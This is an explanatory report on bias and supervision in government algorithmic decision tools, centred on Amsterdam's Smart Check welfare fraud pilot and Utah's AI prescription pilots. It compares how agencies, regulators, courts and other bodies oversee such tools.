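By the city's chosen measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

The team tried to correct the bias by *reweighting* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among cases that had not warranted investigation.

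Suppose the data contains 200 people with a non-Western nationality, 120 of whom had made an error. If each of those 120 counts as five-sixths of a case, and each of the other 80 counts as one and a quarter, the totals become 100 and 100. The team could also weight the Western applicants to get an even split, so that errors appear equally common in both groups. Nationality is not an input to the model. But if foreigners are more likely to have had several past addresses, and the model had treated this as suspicious partly for that reason, it will now treat it as less suspicious.

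This worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than its caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

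But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and reweighting widened this gap, which the city had not looked for. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting could similarly shift errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates. The size of the effect depends on the data, so an agency has to check each group's error rates after every correction.

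### What happened in the live pilot

According to Lighthouse, the city ran all incoming applications through the reweighted model from June to August 2023, and the model's flags now had real consequences. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications over the whole pilot, which the city says began in April.

Smart Check was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The nationality bias had also reversed, so the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

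Investigations probably increased because the team had trained the model on data in which most cases warranted investigation, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would also have made any remaining bias less harmful. With a 22% gap, a model that wrongly flags 20 of every 100 men wrongly flags about 24 of every 100 women, while one that wrongly flags only 5 men wrongly flags about 6 women.

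The reversal is harder to explain, but the base rates may have changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when only the base rates change, some measures stay the same while others can drift. The share of blameless people flagged stays the same, but the measure Amsterdam chose can drift because it also depends on how many blameless people there are.

That may have affected the results, but it probably does not explain the reversal. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 150 of every 1,000 people in each group, which was 28% of blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants. If only 100 of every 1,000 live applications in each group warranted investigation, those rates would produce about 255 wrong flags per 1,000 among the Dutch and 335 among the non-Dutch. The model would again be biased against non-Dutch applicants,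 whereas the pilot found the opposite.

Chance may have played a part, because 1,600 applications are not many once they are divided into groups. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in nine even if the model treated men and women identically. The city could have reduced this uncertainty by running the pilot for longer, but more people would have faced investigations.

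The city's own account, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was "inconclusive". Sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that they did, while Lighthouse says the model had replaced them, so the city had no direct comparison. The evidence that the pilot's errors fell unevenly is therefore stronger than the evidence on whether the model beat the caseworkers.

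In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's work.

### Proof that such models cannot work, or that supervision can?

Critics see Smart Check as evidence that governments should not build such models. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had called its problems "unfixable" before the pilot. He warned that correcting the results for migrants as a whole could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to detect because the groups are so small. If 20 migrant women from one district apply and the model wrongly flags three of them, nobody can tell whether that is bias or chance.

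Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, goes further and argues that equal error rates would not make a system just. He thinks fairness measures can alert an agency to a problem, but the agency should never treat them as targets. An agency could flag every group equally and still give people no explanation or way to appeal. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, reached a related conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She found that the measures can show the size of a difference between groups but not whether it is justified, according to *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, the university's news site.

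Weerts thinks fraud models could work in some cases if agencies built them well, but doubts that this is the most efficient use of money. De Zwart asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. If that model made an error, someone might get an unnecessary letter, which is much less harmful than a home visit.

These are good reasons to hesitate before building a fraud model, but one failed pilot can't prove that every such model will fail. The pilot had a small training set and a threshold that was probably wrong. The mathematical conflict between the measures isn't a decisive argument against fraud models either, because it applies to any imperfect way of selecting people, including a caseworker's judgement.

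The other reading is that supervision worked. The city tested its model before relying on it, measured the results of the pilot and stopped within months, whereas Rotterdam scored people for about four years. It also let outsiders check its work, although privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records. Its staff instead ran Lighthouse's tests on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse had to place some trust in the city, which could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results. Even so, such access is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of systems that governments actually use.

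The evidence fits this reading better, although the supervision had gaps. The benefit recipients had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did, and elected councillors heard of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. Real applicants also faced unnecessary investigations during the pilot. But the city found the problem itself and ended the project before the model came into routine use.

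### The caseworkers were biased too

When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to having caseworkers do the first screening. It already knew they were biased, because it had measured their errors as a baseline for the model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The model wrongly flagged those same groups more often in the pilot, so stopping it may have done little to change which groups were wrongly investigated more often. Stopping it probably did reduce the total number of wrongful investigations, since the model had sent more people to investigators.

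Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. The caseworkers could not have met that standard either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision" because it restored a process with biases of its own. A city can defend holding a new tool to a higher standard because it is responsible for any harm the tool adds, but that doesn't justify leaving the old process alone once its bias is known.

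The city has been slower to deal with its caseworkers' bias. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. A second official already checked each decision on an application, and the city planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion.

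Random checks would be an improvement because they would show whether caseworkers' suspicions match the actual error rate in each group. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

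## What must adequate supervision include?

Adequate supervision starts before an agency builds a decision tool and lasts until the agency has put right any harm the tool did. Amsterdam's careful bias tests, for example, could not settle whether the city should have been building a fraud model at all. The failures in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and elsewhere point to eight elements:

1. legal authority and a good reason to use the tool
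2. an impact assessment
3. a trial without consequences for anyone
4. case review by officials who can change the result
5. monitoring of errors by group
6. a stopping rule fixed in advance
7. notice and reasons for the people affected
8. appeal and repair, including for those who never complain

No study seems to have tested all eight together. For some of them, the main evidence is the harm that followed where they were missing.

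An invented example can show what each requirement involves. Every winter, an agency receives 100,000 claims for a heating allowance of €600. Before paying, its officials check 5,000 claims chosen at random and find errors in 4% of them. The check delays payment of those claims by three weeks. The agency now wants to use a model to choose which 5,000 claims to check.

### What it means to control a tool

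Philosophers call the aim of such supervision *meaningful human control*. The idea has been prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that the purpose of such control there is to keep humans responsible for deaths.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of autonomous systems. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons that ought to guide the people using it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Robodebt failed this condition because the law required actual earnings for each fortnight, while the software used an average. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person who designs or runs the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for the results. An agency fails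 this condition if only its engineers understand the model and only the officials who sign the refusals accept responsibility for them.

Neither condition requires an official to approve every case. A program that pays a benefit automatically can meet both if its rules follow the law and a manager who understands them answers for the results. A refusal that an official signs without reading may fail both. But the conditions set no limit on wrong refusals and no method for finding them, so an agency also needs more concrete checks.

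### A lawful and convincing reason to use the tool

Legal authority comes first because software can repeat an unlawful decision thousands of times before a court hears a case. The agency should have a written legal opinion on exactly what the tool calculates and give it to any outside body that investigates. Robodebt's managers could not have met this requirement, because the government's own lawyers had doubted income averaging before the scheme began.

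A lawful tool can still be a bad idea. Green proposes two stages that an agency must complete before it uses a tool. In the first, the agency justifies the tool in writing. It must consider whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it would be unjust however accurate the tool became. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. If the use crosses no red line, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Green calls a tool trustworthy if outsiders can inspect it and it has passed rigorous tests for the task, which must be stricter when the stakes are higher.

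| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy tool** | Mainly or only the tool decides | Mainly or only people decide; the tool helps if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy tool** | Mainly or only people decide; the tool helps if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

A well-tested model could do most of the work of choosing which heating claims to check, since that needs little discretion. But it should have little or no part in deciding whether a confused widower must repay last year's allowance, which needs a great deal of discretion.

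The agency must also show that its officials make better decisions with the tool than without it. Green suggests quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who will use the tool. He says everyone should assume that case review does not work until such tests prove otherwise. None of the 41 policies he surveyed required such tests.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the tool. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the council approves or rejects the technology after a public meeting.

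Supervisors need the power to reject an AI system; without it, they are only consulted. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was used.

Green does not measure whether public approval leads to better tools. A majority may also welcome a harsh tool aimed at an unpopular minority. At the height of concern about benefit fraud, Dutch MPs might well have approved a model that treated foreign nationality as a risk. Public approval is therefore a useful extra requirement, but it can't replace the legal and ethical ones.

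### An assessment of whom the tool may harm

An impact assessment should identify the people a tool may harm while the design is still easy to change. One of the most detailed methods is the Dutch assessment of human rights and algorithms (IAMA), which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) updated it in *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*. The method also covers systems that are not AI, so an agency could use it for a scheme like Robodebt.

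The IAMA is a structured discussion in which the team responsible for the tool has to answer each question together (Government of the Netherlands, 2022, English version). Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who evaluated completed assessments for the ministry, counted 57 questions in the original version. The last column below applies each part of the IAMA to the invented heating model.

| Part | Questions | Subject | Example for the heating model |
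|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | 8 | Aims, intended effects and conditions | Does the agency want to save money or to pay the right people? |
| What? | 23 | Data and algorithm | Do past checks represent all claimants? |
| How? | 19 | Introduction and use | What happens to a claim while an official checks it? |
| Human rights | 7 | Effects on rights and their justification | Will some groups wait for their money more often? |

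*Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, a page from Data School, the Utrecht group behind the method, reduces the assessment to a few questions: which rights the algorithm might infringe, how likely that is, how badly it would affect a person, and whether the effect is proportionate to the algorithm's purpose.

Suppose the heating model gives a claim a higher score when other claims come from the same address. This threatens the right to equal treatment, because tenants who share a house, many of them recent immigrants, will almost certainly face more checks. A tenant could spend three weeks in an unheated room in January. That may be proportionate when two claims are clearly duplicates, but not when two families live on different floors. The team therefore has the engineers add flat numbers to the data before training the model.

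An assessment is genuine if it can change the system's design, so an outsider should compare the design before and after the assessment. The Dutch benefits service approved its assessment of the childcare model only after it had scrapped the model.

The evidence on the IAMA is mixed. Utrecht University's *FRAIA in action* (2024) describes pilots at 15 Dutch public bodies. Participants found it useful for discussion but slow at times, and they struggled to bring together everyone they needed. Blijden and colleagues then examined ten completed assessments. In four, the teams had answered the great majority of questions fully and with reasons, but the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just keywords. Teams also tended to write from the agency's point of view rather than that of the people the tool might affect.

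Only five organisations supplied documents, and all had volunteered, so the average Dutch assessment may well be worse. All five said the IAMA had started an ethical discussion, which several thought they would otherwise barely have had. But Blijden and colleagues judged only whether the answers addressed the questions, not whether they were true, and nobody has yet shown that an IAMA prevents harm.

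### A trial that affects nobody

An assessment covers only the problems its writers can imagine, so the agency also needs to test the tool on real claims. The heating agency can run its model for one winter while paying everyone as before. After the payments have gone out, officials check 500 claims that the model would have chosen and 500 random ones, without knowing which are which. The agency promises not to reclaim any money.

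Suppose the officials find 60 errors among the claims the model chose and 20 among the same number chosen at random. The model finds errors three times as often as random checks do. But of the 440 correct claims it chose, 110 came from people who had recently separated from a partner, although such people make up only 5% of claimants. The model had learned to associate new bank accounts with errors, and people often open one after a separation. The checks revealed this problem, which nobody on the assessment team had anticipated, without anyone losing a heated home.

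Before the trial, the agency should write down what result would make it abandon the tool. Robodebt's managers saw in 2014 that averaged debts rarely matched hand-calculated ones, and they carried on. Amsterdam provides better evidence that trials work, since a test that didn't affect real decisions exposed its model's bias against foreign applicants. But the corrected model behaved differently in the live pilot, so the agency should follow such a test with a small, closely watched introduction before full use.

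### Case review that can change the result

The usual reason for case review is to catch errors. Corrêa and colleagues give two other reasons, that a human can take responsibility for the decision and can show empathy. Their example of empathy is a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing student has been caring for siblings. An official could likewise extend the heating deadline for someone who missed it while in hospital, even though the tool had applied the rule correctly.

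The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective review from research by Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives the official a way to intervene and override it.
- The official has the information needed to understand and judge the result.
- The official is genuinely free to override it.
- The official's intentions fit the role, which means trying to protect people from unfair results and not just to clear the backlog.

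The agency is mainly responsible for creating these conditions, by giving staff enough time and proper training and by protecting those who disagree with the tool. Without these conditions, formal power to override the tool may have little effect, as Poland's job centres show. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged overrides or banned them.

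Meeting the four conditions does not guarantee good review. The American bail judges could override their algorithm, but most of them made worse decisions than the algorithm when they did. The heating agency therefore has to test its reviewers with planted errors, much as airports test baggage screeners. Airport software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then shows the screeners whether they spotted them. The agency should also set a minimum share of planted errors that officials must catch.

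The agency could also assign two officials to each refusal. It is safer for them to decide separately, because the second may simply agree with the first if they see the first one's decision. Using two officials costs more, but the heating agency refuses only a few hundred claims a year.

### Monitoring errors and knowing when to stop

Once a tool is in use, monitoring should show whether it still works and whom it fails. Figures that are easy to collect can mislead. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean the tool is very good, or that police accept its recommendations without checking them. An agency needs to know how often the results were right, separately for each group that the tool might treat worse.

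Agencies with many cases often check only a sample. The EDPS warns that this finds errors after the harm is done and doesn't help people outside the sample. Suppose the heating agency refuses 600 claims and rechecks a random 60. If 3 of the 60 were wrong, about 27 other households have probably lost their allowance by mistake, and the agency doesn't know which. Rechecking all 600 at half an hour each would take 300 hours, about two months' work for one official. Sampling makes more sense for the tens of thousands of claims the agency approves.

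A stopping rule sets the point at which these figures require action. The heating agency could commit to pausing the model if appeals overturn more than 10% of its refusals, or if correct claims from any group are checked one and a half times as often as other correct claims for two months running. It should set these limits before launch, when managers have less to lose by admitting failure. It also needs a way to carry on without the model, in this case by returning to random checks. Rotterdam had a bias test but did not use it, so agencies need a duty to apply such measures and act on the results.

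#### Utah's prescriptions

Utah has used such rules to reduce human review in stages. In two pilots in 2026, the state waived some of its rules so that a company's AI could prescribe medicine. In the first, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. In the second, which Nolla Health announced in October, an AI can issue new prescriptions for acne. Companies run these tools, but a public agency could introduce its own in the same way.

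| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two doctors each |
| Stage 2: review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Stage 3: review of a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | 10% of prescriptions, plus every escalation or side effect |

The renewal stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The state can end the Doctronic pilot at any time, for any reason. The draft's benchmarks include agreement between doctors and the AI, but the draft sets no minimum level. To move to the next stage of the acne pilot, by contrast, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval, according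 to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

A stopping rule with a numerical target has to specify in advance how to count the results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Under a 95% target, the AI would fail by the first count but pass by the second.

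"No serious adverse events" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none among 100 patients. That may be enough evidence for an acne cream, but it would be far too little for a riskier drug.

The renewals pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, which suggests that the stages restrain the company. Supervision is weaker on independence, because the published results come from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the call because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That reason was fair for the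 first stage but will no longer apply in the third.

Outside opinion on Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilot is divided. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the law professor Michelle Mello sees both meaningful safeguards and potential drawbacks. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) considers the state's approach flawed and urges wariness.

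### Notice, appeal and repair

People can't challenge a tool they don't know about. Before Doctronic's AI handles a renewal, the company must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state. Patients have to acknowledge this before they continue.

A refusal also needs reasons specific enough to dispute. The heating agency could test its letters by showing them to people who have never worked there and asking what evidence would prove the decision wrong. "We have a record of another claim from Flat 2, in the name of J. Novak" would pass, because the claimant can show that J. Novak moved out in May. There is little direct evidence on how many errors good letters correct, but in Michigan, bad notice meant that many people learned of the accusation too late to appeal.

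Appeals help only the people who bring them. When an appeal exposes a fault in the tool, the agency should search its records for every case with the same facts and correct those cases without waiting to hear from the people affected. If a recently separated woman wins her appeal over a new bank account, the agency might find 40 others in her position. A simple test is to compare how many people had their cases corrected with how many complained. If the numbers are equal, the agency is handling complaints without repairing the fault, as Robodebt's managers did.

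Someone must also pay to repair the harm. In the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. An agency that buys a tool could insist on a similar clause, but the agency would still owe its own remedy to the people it harmed.

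### Does supervision delay help?

Supervision takes time, and people can suffer while they wait. Medical Economics (2026) quotes a warning about patients who run out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skip doses, which raises their risk of a stroke or heart attack. Supervision may also protect a human process that is no better than the AI, as when Amsterdam went back to caseworkers it knew were biased.

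This objection is serious because delay also harms people, even if the press doesn't report it. The best response is to apply the same measurements to the old process. A new tool can be imperfect, but it should do better than the officials it replaces without making things much worse for any group. The agency can find out whether it does only by measuring those officials' errors first.

An agency can also separate the part of a tool that helps people from the part that may harm them. Suppose the heating agency takes three weeks to pay anyone, and simple software could approve 80,000 straightforward claims on the day they arrive. If it wrongly approved 1% of them, the agency would lose €480,000, or €6 for each household paid three weeks sooner. A government might reasonably accept that loss after a short trial. The agency can delay using the model that selects people for checks until after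 a full trial, and officials can keep deciding all refusals.

Utah can't simply automate every approval in medicine, because a wrong one can injure the patient. The benefits of speed also need evidence. About three months into the renewals pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

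### How strict should supervision be?

An agency should count the cost of supervision when deciding whether to use a tool, and shouldn't use one it can't afford to supervise. If the heating model finds errors in 12% of 5,000 checks instead of 4%, it prevents 400 more wrong payments a year, worth €240,000. If the assessment and trial cost €80,000 once and monitoring costs €60,000 a year, the agency still gains €460,000 over three years. A town with a tenth of the claims would prevent only €24,000 of wrong payments a year. If its monitoring cost even half as much, the town would lose money and should keep its random checks.

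Supervision should be stricter the more harm a mistake can do, the harder that harm is to reverse, the more people the tool affects, and the less likely they are to notice a mistake. The following scale is one reasonable way to apply this.

| | Letter inviting people to claim | Check that delays a payment | Refusal, debt or loss of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Short screening | Full assessment and trial | Full assessment, trial and public approval |
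| Case review | None | An official decides after the check | An official with the full file decides before anything takes effect |
| Monitoring | Yearly sample | Errors by group every quarter | Errors by group every month, and outside audits |
| If errors exceed the limit | Correct the tool | Pause the tool | Stop the tool and trace everyone affected |

The first step is deciding which tools need a full assessment, and even this can be difficult. In the Utrecht pilots, some Dutch agencies could not tell whether their technology involved an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. Utrecht University and Blijden and colleagues therefore both recommend a quick scan to decide whether a tool needs a full IAMA. This would save effort on harmless tools, but an agency could also classify a dangerous tool as harmless, so someone outside the project should check a few of the scans that rule out a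 full IAMA.

Some elements of supervision should stay in place even when the stakes are low. Even a minor tool needs a legal basis, and anyone who loses something because of it needs a reason and a way to object. Small harms can also add up. A tool that wrongly delays 1% of a million payments affects 10,000 people.

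## Who should supervise?

An agency has to supervise its own decision tools, because it has the data and the engineers and can act before anyone is harmed. But it may want to protect a tool it has spent years building, so at least one outside body needs the power to examine and stop it. Regulators, auditors, courts, journalists and others have all exposed faults in such tools, but none of them is at once independent, expert, powerful and able to act early.

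### The agency's own staff

Many organisations divide responsibility for risk using a model called the *three lines of defence*. The first line is the people who build, run and use a tool, who must find and reduce its risks in their daily work. The second is specialist staff, such as an ethics officer, who write the rules, advise their colleagues and check that they comply. The third is the internal auditors, who report to the head of the organisation and check whether everyone else is doing their job.

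At the invented heating agency, the manager in charge of the model would look at its errors every month. An ethics officer would ask why the model keeps flagging people who have recently separated. An auditor would later check whether the manager had done anything about it.

Insiders can work quickly and see the whole system, as Amsterdam's staff did when they found the biases in their own fraud model. But insiders work for the organisation that wants the tool. *Embedding ethical AI risks in public sector risk management practice* (Sattlegger and Bharosa, 2024) surveyed people who manage such risks in Dutch public bodies and interviewed 11 practitioners and experts. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisation used the three lines model, mostly for privacy and data security, and several added that it existed mainly on paper.

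Almost all respondents (94%) wanted ethical risks to be part of ordinary risk management, but only 20% said they already were. Most disagreed that the duties of a tool's owners, users and developers were clear (63%) and that their organisation independently audited how it handled these risks (64%). Ethics officers tended to see themselves as advisers and avoided supervising colleagues. One respondent said that directors all call ethics important but drop it first when it conflicts with something else they want.

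Only 54 people completed most of the survey, and the researchers recruited them partly through their own professional networks, so the percentages are rough. People who care about ethics were probably more likely to answer, so the average Dutch agency may be doing worse than theirs.

### Regulators

A data protection authority is independent of the agencies it supervises. It can demand documents, impose fines and order an agency to stop using personal data unlawfully. The Dutch authority, the AP, established that the childcare benefits model had discriminated by nationality, though only after the tax service had stopped using it.

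Getting the tax authority to change has taken much longer. In August 2025 the AP asked it for a plan to test whether the tools that select people for checks comply with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). In March 2026 the AP found that the tax authority had improved its privacy organisation, but that staff were still unsure who was responsible for what. The AP set a deadline of 1 June 2027 to fix this, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament. In November 2026, nearly five years after the first of its two fines, the AP concluded that the tax authority was failing on 10 of the 12 points it had checked. Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026) lists security, algorithms and discrimination among the problems.

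The AP also coordinates the supervision of algorithms across the Netherlands, which it had begun monitoring by 2023. It looks for risks that affect several sectors, publishes regular reports and shares knowledge with other inspectorates, which still supervise their own fields. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) rated the country on nine aspects of controlling AI and gave four of them the lowest rating, "insufficient progress". One of the four was the legal framework and powers for supervision. The government had been slow to name and fund the supervisors for the EU's AI Act.

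The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) will get €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to Monterie's *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (2026). Meanwhile, DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026) reports that complaints and tips from the public rose by 75% in 2025 to more than 13,500. Most concerned organisations that would not reveal or delete personal data. The AP had already warned in its annual report for 2024 that it had too little capacity to supervise algorithms and AI.

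The AP's budget covers all of its work, so it doesn't show how many of its staff can test a model. The government expects to spend up to €11.6 billion on repairing the damage from the childcare benefits scandal, about 200 times the AP's budget for 2027. More money might not have prevented the scandal, since the tax authority gave the AP wrong information, but a regulator with more technical staff could have checked the data itself. In November 2026, the MPs El Boujdaini and Kathmann proposed in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s* (2026) that the government list what supervision of the AI Act will require.

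### Auditors and ombudsmen

A national audit office examines how the government spends money and whether its programmes work. It usually has wide access to official records and can compare many agencies. The US Government Accountability Office, for example, reviewed 20 federal agencies' lists of their AI systems and found 15 incomplete or inaccurate (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*). Nobody complaining about a single decision could have discovered that. But audit offices generally make recommendations that an agency can ignore, and an audit of the paperwork doesn't show whether the tools work.

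Ombudsmen investigate complaints free of charge, which helps people who can't afford a lawyer. They can also notice when several complaints have the same cause. But most cannot overturn a decision, and few have staff who can examine software. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman failed to question Robodebt's legality in 2017. The office's 2026 report on aged care was much tougher, but the office still did not test whether the algorithm's results were right.

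In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, researchers asked staff of a Dutch municipal ombudsman, among others, to map how the welfare tool Avola is run and supervised. The ombudsman's staff added less to the map than the other groups. They cared more about how a decision affects a person than about how the system works, and one pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. An ombudsman should keep that focus on the person, but needs access to a technical expert to prove that similar complaints come from a single software fault.

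### Courts and the SyRI judgment

SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined tax, benefits, housing and other personal data from different Dutch government bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the state over it. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI broke human rights and privacy law (DutchNews' *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020)).

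The judges accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud, but they objected that the legislation behind SyRI had too few safeguards for such a serious intrusion into private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise adapt to it. As a result, the people the model flagged could not defend themselves, and the court could not check whether it discriminated.

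The claimants therefore won without proving that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. This matters because outsiders can rarely prove an error in a secret model. An ombudsman could only have recommended more openness, while the court made it unlawful to keep using SyRI without that openness.

But courts have to wait for someone with the time and money to sue, and they rule only on the case in front of them. Rotterdam kept using its own fraud model to score people on welfare for more than a year after the SyRI judgment. Judges can also add to the harm, as the Dutch Council of State did when it upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits for years.

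### Parliaments and journalists

A parliament can outlaw a tool, refuse to pay for it and make ministers answer questions in public. The Dutch inquiry of 2020 brought down a government, which no regulator could have done. But politicians tend to pay attention to harm only after a scandal. Before the scandal, they may want tougher action, as Dutch MPs did against benefit fraud. Local politicians may not even know that a tool exists, as was the case for years in Amsterdam.

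Journalists have no official powers, but they can investigate any tool without waiting for a complaint, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam. However, they usually need the agency's cooperation to examine a model properly, and few agencies cooperate. Journalists also move on to other stories, so they can't monitor a tool's errors every month.

### The people affected

A *participation council* like Amsterdam's lets people who use a public service advise the agency that runs it. Its members know things that engineers may not, such as why someone on welfare might have had four addresses in two years. They are also more likely to ask whether the agency should build an AI tool at all.

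Amsterdam's council did ask, but it could only advise, so the city was free to carry on with its fraud model. Some agencies don't consult at all. The Dutch municipality that uses Avola lacked the capacity to involve citizens in its impact assessment, although the assessment method encourages this.

A council can't represent every claimant, and giving it a veto would let a few unelected people block a useful tool. A reasonable compromise would be to make the agency publish a written answer to each objection and let the council take unresolved objections to a regulator.

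### How the supervisors compare

The table gives a judgement about the typical body of each kind. Powers differ between countries.

| | Independence | Technical skill | Access to code and data | Power to stop a tool | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own staff | Low | Varies | Full, unless a supplier holds them | Only with managers' support | Before and during use |
| Data protection or algorithm regulator | High | Medium, with few specialists | Can demand them | Yes, if the tool breaks the law it enforces | Mostly after harm |
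| National audit office | High | Medium | Wide | No | Mostly after harm |
| Ombudsman | High | Low | Can usually demand documents | No | After complaints |
| Court | High | Low, relies on experts | Whatever the parties disclose | Yes, if the tool is unlawful | Mostly after harm |
| Parliament | Independent of the agency but not of party politics | Low | Through ministers and inquiries | Yes, by changing the law or the budget | Mostly after a scandal |
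| Journalists | High | Varies | Whatever they can obtain | No | Mostly after harm |
| Participation council | Medium | Low, but knows claimants' lives | Whatever the agency shares | No | Before use, if asked |

The people who can act early mostly lack the power to stop a tool, while courts and regulators have that power but hear about problems late. One remedy is to make agencies notify a regulator before they introduce any tool that can refuse people money or care. The regulator could choose a few of these tools to test, without telling agencies in advance which ones, and would not have to approve every tool.

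### What algorithm registers reveal and omit

Outside supervisors first have to know that a tool exists, and the main purpose of an algorithm register is to give them that information. Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which showed what each tool was for, whether it was in use and who had built it. About 86% of the tools were for the government's own employees, and 21% used personal information.

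The entries included much less about how officials work with the tools. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for instance, helps flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other tool in the register. Yet its entry barely mentions how officers check a flag before acting on it. Entries rarely described staff training, and many did not mention that the tool could be wrong.

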